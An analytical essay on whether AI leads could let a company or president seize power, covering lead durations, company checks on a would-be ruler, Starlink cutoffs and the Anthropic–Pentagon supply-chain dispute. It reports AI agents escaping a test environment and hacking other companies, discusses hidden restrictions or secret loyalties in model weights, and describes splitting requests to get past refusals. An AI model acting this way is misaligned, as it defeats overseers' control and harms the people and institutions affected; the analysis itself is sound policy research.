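Engineers change jobs and take their knowledge with them. Competitors study published papers and released products, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps them. A thief with enough compute could wipe out a lead overnight by copying a model's weights. If every important discovery reaches the other holders within d months, no lead that rests on discoveries can last longer than d months.

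This argument is strong in ordinary conditions, but faster progress weakens it in two ways. If output doubles every 4.5 months, a discovery that takes four months to spread gives its owner a lead of a factor of about 1.9. If output doubles every month, the same delay gives a factor of 16. The delay may also get longer. If AI does most of the research inside a company, fewer people know how its best systems work, so fewer can take that knowledge to a competitor. Theft might become more important as other ways for knowledge to spread are closed off.

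Shared suppliers also limit the leader, because it can't easily get hardware that isn't also for sale to its rivals. But a leader with more money can still outbid them.

Compute may also limit how far a lead in software can grow. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers might not achieve much without chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that much depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. If it can do so easily, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is at least possible. If not, compute caps research effort however many AI researchers a company runs, and an explosion would require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that human researchers could have started one on their own.

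Historical data have not settled whether experiments are the bottleneck, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The answer matters a lot for a balance between rivals. If experiments are the bottleneck, a company with a few months' lead in ideas cannot pull far ahead of competitors with a similar number of chips, and the strongest holder would be whoever had the most compute.

Even an excellent weapon design has to be manufactured. Chan and colleagues point out that very capable AI would still have to wait for physical experiments, supplies of specialised materials and perhaps regulatory approval. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, JS Denain and Anson Ho doubt claims that automated research will rapidly produce advanced nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft. They argue that such predictions are often based only on improvements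 in AI, with too little analysis of how hard the technology is to build.

Slow manufacturing does not necessarily help rivals catch up. Suppose the leader designs a new weapon today and needs a year to produce it. A rival three months behind will have its own design in three months and its own weapon in fifteen. The leader still has the weapon to itself for three months, just as it would if production were instant. The year of manufacturing does give others a chance to notice the factory and intervene, though a cyberattack may give no such warning.

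Progress may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. A leader might then become far better at hacking while remaining ordinary at persuasion or running a factory. It could disable other holders' systems long before it could govern a country. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could also speed up cyber defence, though they acknowledge that human procedures could slow the defenders down.

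### What the public record shows

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

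These figures can make the competition look closer than it is, because they measure how long each model led, and a company that replaces its own leading model stays ahead. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering), OpenAI's o1-mini appears in September 2024 and o1 in December. Google DeepMind was the next company to take the record, at the end of March 2025. OpenAI therefore led for about six and a half months, nearly twice as long as o1 did by itself.

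GPT-4's long lead also shows that ratios alone can mislead. If software had been improving at the recent rate, a year's lead would have been worth a factor of more than six, yet OpenAI was nowhere near being able to overpower a government. A sixfold advantage is dangerous only if the AI is good enough at something that matters for seizing power.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. An agency or regional government with enough chips could therefore run a model about four months behind the leader's. This limits how far weaker holders can fall behind, as long as someone keeps releasing such models.

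The gap looks larger when measured by score. It averages eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which eight points would take almost seven months. The two estimates may differ because progress was faster than usual in 2026 or because large individual releases distort the averages. Either way, "four months behind" may understate the gap.

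Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. This is another indication of how far a determined competitor falls behind, but the lag may differ among holders in one country, who can hire each other's staff more easily.

None of these leads came from a period of runaway progress. It is harder to tell whether such a period is approaching. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. But Epoch's index has so far risen in a straight line.

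Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which better AI would keep speeding up its own development without more staff or compute. Their test multiplies three numbers:

- how strongly progress in algorithms responds to research effort, which they put at about 1;
- how strongly research effort responds to better AI, for which they have almost no direct evidence;
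- how strongly AI capability responds to better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1. The missing number must therefore be above 1/6.5, or roughly 0.15, which means each extra point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

Anthropic engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude gained 16 points between early 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, so their productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point was probably lower, but they also think it is rising.

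A return below the threshold can still help a leader. If each point raised research productivity by 9 per cent, a company eight points ahead would be about twice as productive at research as a rival that had only the weaker model. Its acceleration would not be self-sustaining, but it would have a good chance of staying in front. Cunningham and colleagues expect that, if acceleration became self-sustaining, companies with small differences in technical skill could end up with very different amounts of power.

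### Leads that do not appear in the rankings

Public rankings mostly compare models that outsiders can use. Companies use new models internally first, sometimes months before release, according to Forethought. The actual lead is therefore the apparent lead, plus the time the leader holds its models back, minus the time the rival holds back its own. If two companies look level but one holds its models back for five months and the other for one, the first is four months ahead.

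A four-month delay in releasing a model might be harmless if models improve slowly. If output doubles every month, the same delay gives the company a 16-fold lead that nobody outside it can see. Companies also have good safety reasons to delay a dangerous model, so secrecy is most likely when the lead is most valuable.

A company can also release a model to only some people. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Partners in Project Glasswing had already been using the model to find and fix bugs before its public release. In June, according to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos.

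Anthropic used this head start to get flaws repaired. A first mover could instead have kept them secret and used them against other holders. Anthropic controlled the partners' access, so it could decide who would be able to protect themselves first. A security agency outside the programme might have known that the model existed but been unable to test its own networks with it.

Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers. A ranking based on what ordinary customers can use will therefore leave out one of the abilities that matter most in a conflict between holders.

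Rankings also leave out quantity. If two companies have equally good models, the one that can run ten times as many copies is stronger. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could already generate enough text each day to match the work of two million to 200 million researchers, if its AI were as good as human experts and cost no more to run than today's. That range is so wide that a rival could infer little about the leader's strength even if it knew how many chips the leader had.

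### Ahead of each rival, ahead of all of them, and ahead of the state

A holder can be ahead of every other holder and still be weaker than all of them together. To outweigh n equal rivals, the leader's output has to be more than n times that of each one. Using the formula for leads, that means

L > T × log₂(n).

The table gives the lead the first mover would need, in months, if strength is proportional to research output and rivals can combine their strength without loss.

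| Number of equal rivals | Output doubles every 12 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any lead | Any lead | Any lead |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 19 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 28 | 7 | 2.3 |

Extra rivals help little. Doubling their number lengthens the lead the first mover needs by only the time output takes to double. If output doubles every month, going from three rivals to six adds one month. Slowing progress helps much more, because the required lead is proportional to the doubling time.

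At a doubling time of 4.5 months, a leader facing three equal rivals would need to be about seven months ahead of each to outweigh them combined. OpenAI's run from o1-mini to o1 was close to that length, but this does not mean that OpenAI was close to outweighing everyone else. The end of the run marks only when the first rival caught up on a public test. It doesn't measure compute, hidden models or what the AI could do to an opponent.

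A company with a large research lead would still have to overcome the state's soldiers and police. It would need some way to turn its lead into force, such as seizing control of military systems, building weapons in secret or persuading commanders to help. But a small force can win a coup if the other units stay out of it, so a company that could disrupt military communications at the right moment might need a much smaller force than it would take to defeat the whole army.

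A president who already commands the state's forces may not need a lead in AI. AI good enough to replace reluctant soldiers and officials might be sufficient, even if several companies have something better. He does need those companies to be unable or unwilling to stop him, but that is easier to achieve than getting ahead of them.

A company chief and a president could also each supply what the other lacks. A two-month lead might be too short for the company to take on the army, but long enough for it to give the president AI that carries out orders his soldiers would refuse.

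## What an AI company could do to stop a would-be ruler

AI companies have no soldiers, but a would-be sole ruler may depend on what they sell. A company could refuse to supply him, cut off a service he already uses, or train its models to disobey unlawful orders. It could also protect other institutions from his hackers, publish evidence of his plans, take him to court, or spend money to turn the public against him. Most of these measures would only delay him, so their value depends on how long he needs to find another supplier and how soon he can send police to the company's offices.

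### Refusing to supply him

A company's leaders can refuse a contract, or one use of their product, as soon as they decide to. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. The department gave itself six months to remove Claude from its classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and retraining the people who relied on it would take much longer.

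A delay of months could ruin a coup, but only if no other company supplied a replacement. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that OpenAI and Google were negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, and OpenAI did reach its own agreement. The best public models are usually only weeks or months apart, so the replacement may be almost as good.

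Refusing to supply AI to a plotter is a weaker check when there are more companies, because he needs only one willing supplier. Suppose each company has a 70 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The plotter then has a 30 per cent chance of getting his AI if there is one company, 66 per cent if there are three, and 83 per cent if there are five. Extra companies do help when any one of them can stop him by itself.

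### Cutting off a service

Withdrawing a service works only if the company still controls it. A company that runs a model in its own data centre can close a customer's account within minutes or change the model so that it no longer does certain things. It can do neither when the model runs on a customer's closed network, as Anthropic told the appeals court. Withholding new versions might not help either, since an old one may be good enough for a coup that lasts a week.

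Even a company with full control may act too late. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Seven weeks later Microsoft disabled some of the cloud and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). JNS noted that Unit 8200 had by then moved the recordings, reportedly to Amazon's cloud.

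### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is a well-documented case of a private supplier limiting what an army can do. SpaceX can switch off the service even after the customer has the equipment, much as an AI company can cut off access to a model it runs in its own data centre.

Reuters (2025), citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk told a senior engineer around late September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukrainian troops were trying to retake. The three people thought Musk feared that Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons, a fear some senior American officials shared. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and a Ukrainian military official said an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result, although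 Ukraine later retook the town. One witness said the outage lasted several hours, and another said several days. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it, and Musk had written a few months earlier that "We would never do such a thing."

In a better-known case, Musk refused a request to enable coverage in Crimea. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, originally wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there to stop a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet, but later acknowledged that it had never been on, as Snopes (2023) recounted. Isaacson attributed the refusal to fear of a major war, while Musk later said that American sanctions forbade the service there without special permission. Musk had no military contract at the time because he was giving Ukraine the terminals for free, according to Fortune (2023).

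In February 2026 SpaceX stopped Russian troops in Ukraine from using Starlink. At the request of Ukraine's defence minister, it switched off every terminal in the country except those on a list approved by his ministry, according to BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026). One Ukrainian drone operator thought the Russians had lost half their capacity to attack. Other soldiers noticed little change, and Russian officials denied that the cutoff had affected operations. CEPA, a think tank, reported that assaults had slowed in some sectors but not in others. Within days Russia was delivering large numbers of its own satellite terminals to the front, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research centre. An analyst told The Moscow Times (2026) that Russia would probably need about three months, possibly longer, to scale up a technical solution.

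A supplier can disrupt an army almost at once, but the army may start to recover within days. A company would probably do the most damage by cutting off its AI service during the decisive hours of a coup. If it did so at the first sign of trouble, the plotter would have time to replace the service. But waiting is also risky, because he may control the company by then.

The Ukrainian case probably overstates what an AI company could do at home. Neither Russia nor Ukraine could arrest Musk or occupy SpaceX's headquarters, and no other satellite network could replace Starlink. SpaceX also knew which terminals to leave on because a government gave it a list. In a coup, loyal and rebel units might share the same accounts in the same city, and the ministry that keeps the list might side with the plotter.

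Customers who depend on a supplier also look for ways to reduce its control. In June 2023 the US defence secretary approved a deal for 400 to 500 Starlink terminals in Ukraine, under which the Pentagon would decide where they worked, according to a report in the Deccan Herald. By December 2024 Pentagon contracts covered 3,000 terminals using a more secure military version of the network (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield*, 2024). That was only about 6 per cent of the more than 50,000 terminals Ukraine had received by April 2025. Musk still restricts Starlink's use inside Russia, and in July 2026 President Zelenskyy asked President Trump to help get Musk's permission to use it for strikes there (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, *Moscow views SpaceX’s Starlink as a grave threat*, 2026).

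An army that wants a copy of an AI model on its own network has the same motive, though it may have no plan to break the law. It may simply not want a company to be able to switch off its equipment during a war.

### Models that disobey

A company can train a model to refuse unlawful orders, and this can work even on a closed network because the refusal is part of the weights. The company must do this training before it delivers the model, but after that it does not have to notice a plot or decide under pressure, and every copy can refuse at once.

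A model may not know what an order is for. An officer who wants to arrest the organisers of a protest could ask it to match phone numbers with addresses without saying why. He could also split the job into requests that each look harmless. If the model still refuses, the customer may be able to retrain it or use another one.

A buyer planning a coup may discover early that a model would refuse to help him. According to Axios, Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon could test its models before deploying them, and such a buyer could use these tests to find a model that obeys. A company could try to surprise him by keeping its model's refusals secret. But its customers would have trouble telling a hidden refusal from a secret loyalty to the company, and honest governments would have good reason not to buy from it.

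### Protecting institutions and exposing a plot

A company could also help the institutions that a would-be ruler wants to silence, such as courts, newspapers and election offices. Starlink's first days in Ukraine show how quickly a company can provide such help. A cyberattack had disabled another satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. When a minister publicly asked Musk for Starlink, Musk replied within ten hours that the service was active and that more terminals were on their way. The government also used Starlink to reach data it had stored in the cloud, and a former Ukrainian ambassador told Reuters that "the whole state was preserved."

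An AI company could repair flaws in a court's network or help move its records somewhere safer. It would need the court's permission and access to its systems, which are easier to arrange before a crisis. Some courts and legislatures may rely on networks run by officials who answer to the would-be ruler. Cyber defence also can't stop soldiers from entering the building and unplugging the servers.

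The company has to find out about a plot before it can warn people. SpaceX can see where its terminals are and how fast they are moving, and according to The Moscow Times, the company automatically blocks any moving faster than 70 kilometres an hour, which makes them unusable on drones. The purpose of stored data or a request to an AI model is harder to see. Israel's defence ministry had kept the phone recordings in a closed-off part of Microsoft's cloud, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. Microsoft (2025) opened its review of the recordings only after the press had reported on them.

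Misuse is harder for an AI company to detect in classified work. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported that more than 560 Google employees warned their chief executive that harmful uses of the company's AI on classified projects could occur without their knowledge. A company that runs its own models could search customers' requests for signs of a coup, but it would then be carrying out mass surveillance itself.

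If the company finds good evidence of a plot, it can publish the evidence within minutes. This could spoil a coup that depends on bluff, because by messaging every user of a popular chatbot, the company might tell soldiers that most units have not joined the plotters. However, the government could block the message, and people might not believe a company with an obvious interest in the outcome. A false alarm would also make the next warning less credible.

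Going to court is much slower. It is more useful against an executive coup, because the leader may still want to look lawful. But a ruling helps only if officials obey it. In the Anthropic dispute, a Pentagon official said the company's designation as a supply chain risk still stood despite a federal judge's ruling to the contrary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

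### What money can buy

American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, compared with the roughly $3.3 billion the US government spent on non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. Adam Segal uses these figures in *The AI Balance of Power*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, to show how far the private sector dominates AI.

A 33-fold funding gap does not make AI companies 33 times stronger than the government, even in AI. The public figure leaves out defence spending, the two figures cover different years, and private investment includes much more than research. The private money is also split among many competing companies. A would-be ruler who can take over a company's data centres could also use computing power that private money paid for.

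Over several years, a rich company can buy chips, hire the best researchers, pay lobbyists and lawyers, and support candidates who will defend the courts. This spending might prevent a seizure of power from starting. Money is less useful during the week of a coup. The company could offer to pay the salaries of officials who refuse to cooperate, or buy advertising that urges people to protest. But the government may be able to freeze its bank accounts, and a soldier who expects the coup to succeed will worry that he couldn't keep a bribe.

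*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) notes that by the 19th century the British East India Company had a private army and collected taxes. Modern AI companies have security guards, but they have no army, territory or legal authority to arrest a plotter. They normally rely on the police to protect their staff and buildings, and the police may be taking orders from the plotter. Data centres are also hard to hide and need enormous amounts of electricity, and Singh and Reuel list cutting companies off from the power grid among the ways a state can restrain them.

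A company could run some of its services from another country, where the plotter's police could not reach the machines, but most of its executives, employees and their families would still be in the plotter's country.

### Would a company want to resist?

A company may do best by staying out of the way. Suppose it will be worth 100 if the coup fails and n if it stays neutral and the coup succeeds, but nothing if it resists and loses. Let p be the chance that the coup succeeds if the company stays neutral, and d the amount by which resisting would reduce that chance. Resisting pays only if

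d > p × n/100.

If the coup has an even chance of success and a neutral company would keep 70 per cent of its value if it succeeded, the company would have to reduce that chance by more than 35 percentage points for resistance to make financial sense. If it expected to keep only 10 per cent, a reduction of just over 5 points would be enough. A clever plotter would therefore promise to leave companies alone, and perhaps offer a monopoly to one that helped him. The calculation leaves out conscience, which might lead a company's leaders to resist even at a loss.

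Shareholders would often favour neutrality, because they would bear the losses from resisting while the whole country shared the benefit. A founder with firm control can ignore them and act immediately, but a plotter then has only one person to threaten or win over. "This is not just one company, but one person," the cybersecurity expert Dmitri Alperovitch said of Starlink.

Musk's behaviour suggests several motives. During his public quarrel with Trump in 2025, Trump threatened to end government contracts with Musk's companies, and SpaceX had about $22 billion in such contracts. Musk threatened to decommission a spacecraft that the US government relies on to carry astronauts, then withdrew the threat. During the American war against Iran in 2026, SpaceX used its position to ask for more money. Its executives argued that the Pentagon was paying about $5,000 per terminal for a service worth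 closer to $25,000, Jeans reported for Reuters. Musk has also given up some of his power. According to Militarnyi's *SpaceX relinquishes control of ‘Ukrainian’ Starlink terminals to Pentagon*, Isaacson said Musk handed the Pentagon control of some Ukrainian terminals to distance himself from responsibility for the war.

### Employees as a check inside the company

A company chief also needs people to carry out orders, so employees might stop a chief who tried to help a would-be ruler or become one. They might also push a timid company to resist. Employees have leverage because they understand the systems and competitors would gladly hire many of them.

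Employees of competing companies have already organised together. In February 2026, more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450 signatories, almost 400 of them from Google, and the total later approached a thousand. The signatories argued that the government was dividing the companies by making each afraid that the other would give in, which would work only if nobody knew where the others stood (quoted in Reece, 2026). A public list of names could help with that problem, but the letter did not stop OpenAI from making its agreement.

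*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, drew support from more companies. It appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026).

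This shows that employees of rival companies can find one another and agree on a text. It is weaker evidence that they would defy their employers, because, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic's chief executive also signed and OpenAI publicly supported the aim. They were also asking the government for help, which would be no use if the head of the government were the would-be ruler. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). If almost a quarter withheld their names from a statement that some of their bosses had signed, many more might keep quiet during a coup.

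Employees who go further may lose their jobs. Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* reports that Microsoft fired four people after protests over its work for the Israeli military, during which activists occupied its president's office. Musk's order for the Kherson shutdown shocked some Starlink employees, but staff carried it out. A chief executive who needs only a few engineers for a few minutes can act before other employees have time to write an open letter.

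### A company strong enough to stop a president

An AI company that could stop an illegal coup could also obstruct a lawful government or seize power itself. Musk reportedly cut off Ukrainian troops' Starlink service while their elected government was trying to recover its own territory. His fear of nuclear war may have been reasonable, but nobody had elected him to make that decision. Segal warns that AI companies with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every field, could seize power using cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons.

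*All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, extends this worry to companies with good intentions. Barak argues that believing the "good guys" must win can justify putting one of them in charge, whether that is the government, a safety-conscious company or the AI itself. He thinks that no one should have a monopoly on intelligence, and that bloody revolutions often end in authoritarian regimes.

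Some ways of resisting are much less dangerous than others. A company can refuse a contract or publish evidence without gaining the power to command anyone. But if it can switch off the army's AI, it can demand favours in return for leaving the system on, even if it never gives a general an order. The government could guard against this by demanding a copy it controls, but then the company could no longer switch off the AI to stop a coup.

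Buying from several companies would also make the army less dependent on each of them. Radoslaw Sikorski, Poland's foreign minister, told Reuters that in wartime a country wants duplicated systems, so that it can use one if another fails. Duplication would protect an elected government from a company chief who changed his mind in the middle of a war. A general planning a coup would want it too, because he could carry on if one supplier refused to help.

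## How a government can bring AI companies under its control

If an AI company refuses to supply a government, the government can buy from another company. If it specifically wants the refusing company's technology, or wants to make an example of that company, it can use stronger tools and, in the extreme case, absorb the company. The table lists the main tools in the United States, roughly from mildest to most severe.

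| Tool | Legal basis | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The government's freedom to choose its suppliers | The company, by walking away |
| Early access to new models | Voluntary agreement | The company, unless Congress makes access compulsory |
| Investigation | Laws such as the Federal Trade Commission Act | Courts, if the demands go too far |
| Licensing | A new act of Congress | Congress |
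| Blacklisting | Procurement laws on supply-chain risk | Courts |
| Compulsory orders | The Defense Production Act of 1950 | Courts, or Congress by letting the act lapse |
| Equity stakes | A purchase, or a condition attached to a grant or approval | The owners, or Congress if it takes public money |
| A single state project | Acts of Congress that fund it and, if necessary, make companies join | Congress |
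| Nationalisation | An act of Congress, with compensation for the owners | Congress and the courts |

A single official can change the terms of a government's contracts with AI companies. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A company can refuse the clause, but it then loses the department as a customer.

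Early access lets officials examine or use a model before its release. Anthropic briefed several agencies on Claude Mythos Preview before anyone outside the company could use it. The government learns from such briefings about leads that don't show up in public rankings, while rival companies learn nothing. A president can direct agencies by executive order to ask for early access, but he can force companies to give it only if an act of Congress or the Constitution authorizes him to. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in *Youngstown* (1952), when it blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War.

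In an investigation, officials can demand a company's internal documents without first proving that it did anything wrong. If the company resists, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, has to ask a court to enforce the demand. Licensing would be more powerful, because the regulator could stop a company from operating, or delay its licence while a favoured rival went ahead.

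The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. Congress wrote it with steel and aircraft in mind, and it is much less clear that an order could force a company to remove an AI model's restrictions. The company could argue that a model without them would be a different product.

A government can also become a part-owner of a company. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. Two months earlier it had obtained a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the firm. This share lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in an AI company could in principle include a veto over who receives its model weights.

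A single state project would combine the leading developers into one organisation, as in Hadshar's scenario. After the Second World War, Congress set a precedent by giving a government commission ownership of fissile material and the plants that made it. Full nationalisation also has a precedent. President Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a law passed the year before, and the government returned them in 1920. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes, so taking over a leading AI company could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

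A president generally needs Congress's support to use the most severe tools. That requirement may be only a small obstacle to a president whose party always votes with him, and a leader attempting an executive coup would try to remove it early. A president without Congress's support can still use the milder tools and threaten to use the severe ones.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Department of War worth up to $200 million. The department had already given the company top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, with Anthropic's restrictions on military use in place. Judge Rita Lin gives this history of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

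In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets with no human involved.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, so restricting the government to lawful uses would be a weak limit. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought the models were not yet reliable enough. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence and offered to work with the department on improving them.

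Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from anyone affiliated with the department, or it might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in public on the 26th and called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. The threats do contradict each other as descriptions of the company, but they fit together quite well as pressure, since the first penalized Anthropic for leaving and the second would have stopped it from staying on its own terms.

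President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Department of War and others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all host Anthropic's models and hold defence contracts, so Anthropic might not have survived if they had taken this literally. Government lawyers later conceded that the ban on commercial activity had no basis in law.

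Some agencies, including the government's personnel office, obeyed within hours and blocked Claude. By the end of the following week, Claude was no longer available at the Treasury either. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue in 2026. Even two billion would be twenty times the average annual value of its defence agreement. A company that can afford to lose a contract may therefore still be unable to afford the punishment for refusing it.

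OpenAI announced late the same day that it had reached an agreement for classified use, which gave the department a replacement supplier within hours of the deadline. OpenAI's published account lists similar limits, including no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract lets the department use the models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI relies on existing law, contract language and the safety systems it runs around the models to enforce the limits. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff.

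### The government's case

A commander needs to know that a system will work when he uses it. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. An army could not sensibly depend on such a call during an attack.

Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Semafor reported that this was the American raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied objecting, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection to the use. But officials could reasonably worry about what a supplier might do if it disliked a future operation.

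The department can't identify every behaviour a model has learned by inspecting its weights. A supplier that distrusts its customer could build a hidden restriction into the next version, and tests might miss it. The government also said it needed a broader exclusion because cancelling Anthropic's contract would leave Claude in products that other contractors sell to the military.

Another argument concerns accountability. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But it argues that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations.

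Anthropic replied that it had never tried to run operations. It said it had told the department which uses its product was unfit for, and had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. By Anthropic's account, the department could easily have switched suppliers, and anything it did beyond that was punishment.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company had to sue twice. It challenged the designation under section 3252, a defence procurement law, before Judge Lin in California. The other law, section 4713, is part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company has 60 days to challenge a decision under that law, and that the case goes directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

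On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under section 3252. She delayed it for seven days so that the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

The designation under section 4713 remained in force after the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtained AI during a war, in a passage quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The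 Pentagon was therefore not necessarily defying Lin when it said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk despite her ruling. In September the government told the appeals court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

The two courts then reached opposite results.

| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
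|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Can openly declared restrictions make a company a supply-chain risk? | No, the law is about covert sabotage | Yes |
| Why did the department act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes |
| Result | Anthropic won | The department won, 2–1 |

Lin called the broad measures against Anthropic "illegal and baseless". The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The department's rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract. On 4 March, after declaring the company an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later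 discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and press reports in April said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Lin took all this as evidence that nobody really feared sabotage.

She rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had no power to order agencies to stop using its products, because the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She also left the department free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier, but it could not punish the company for speaking.

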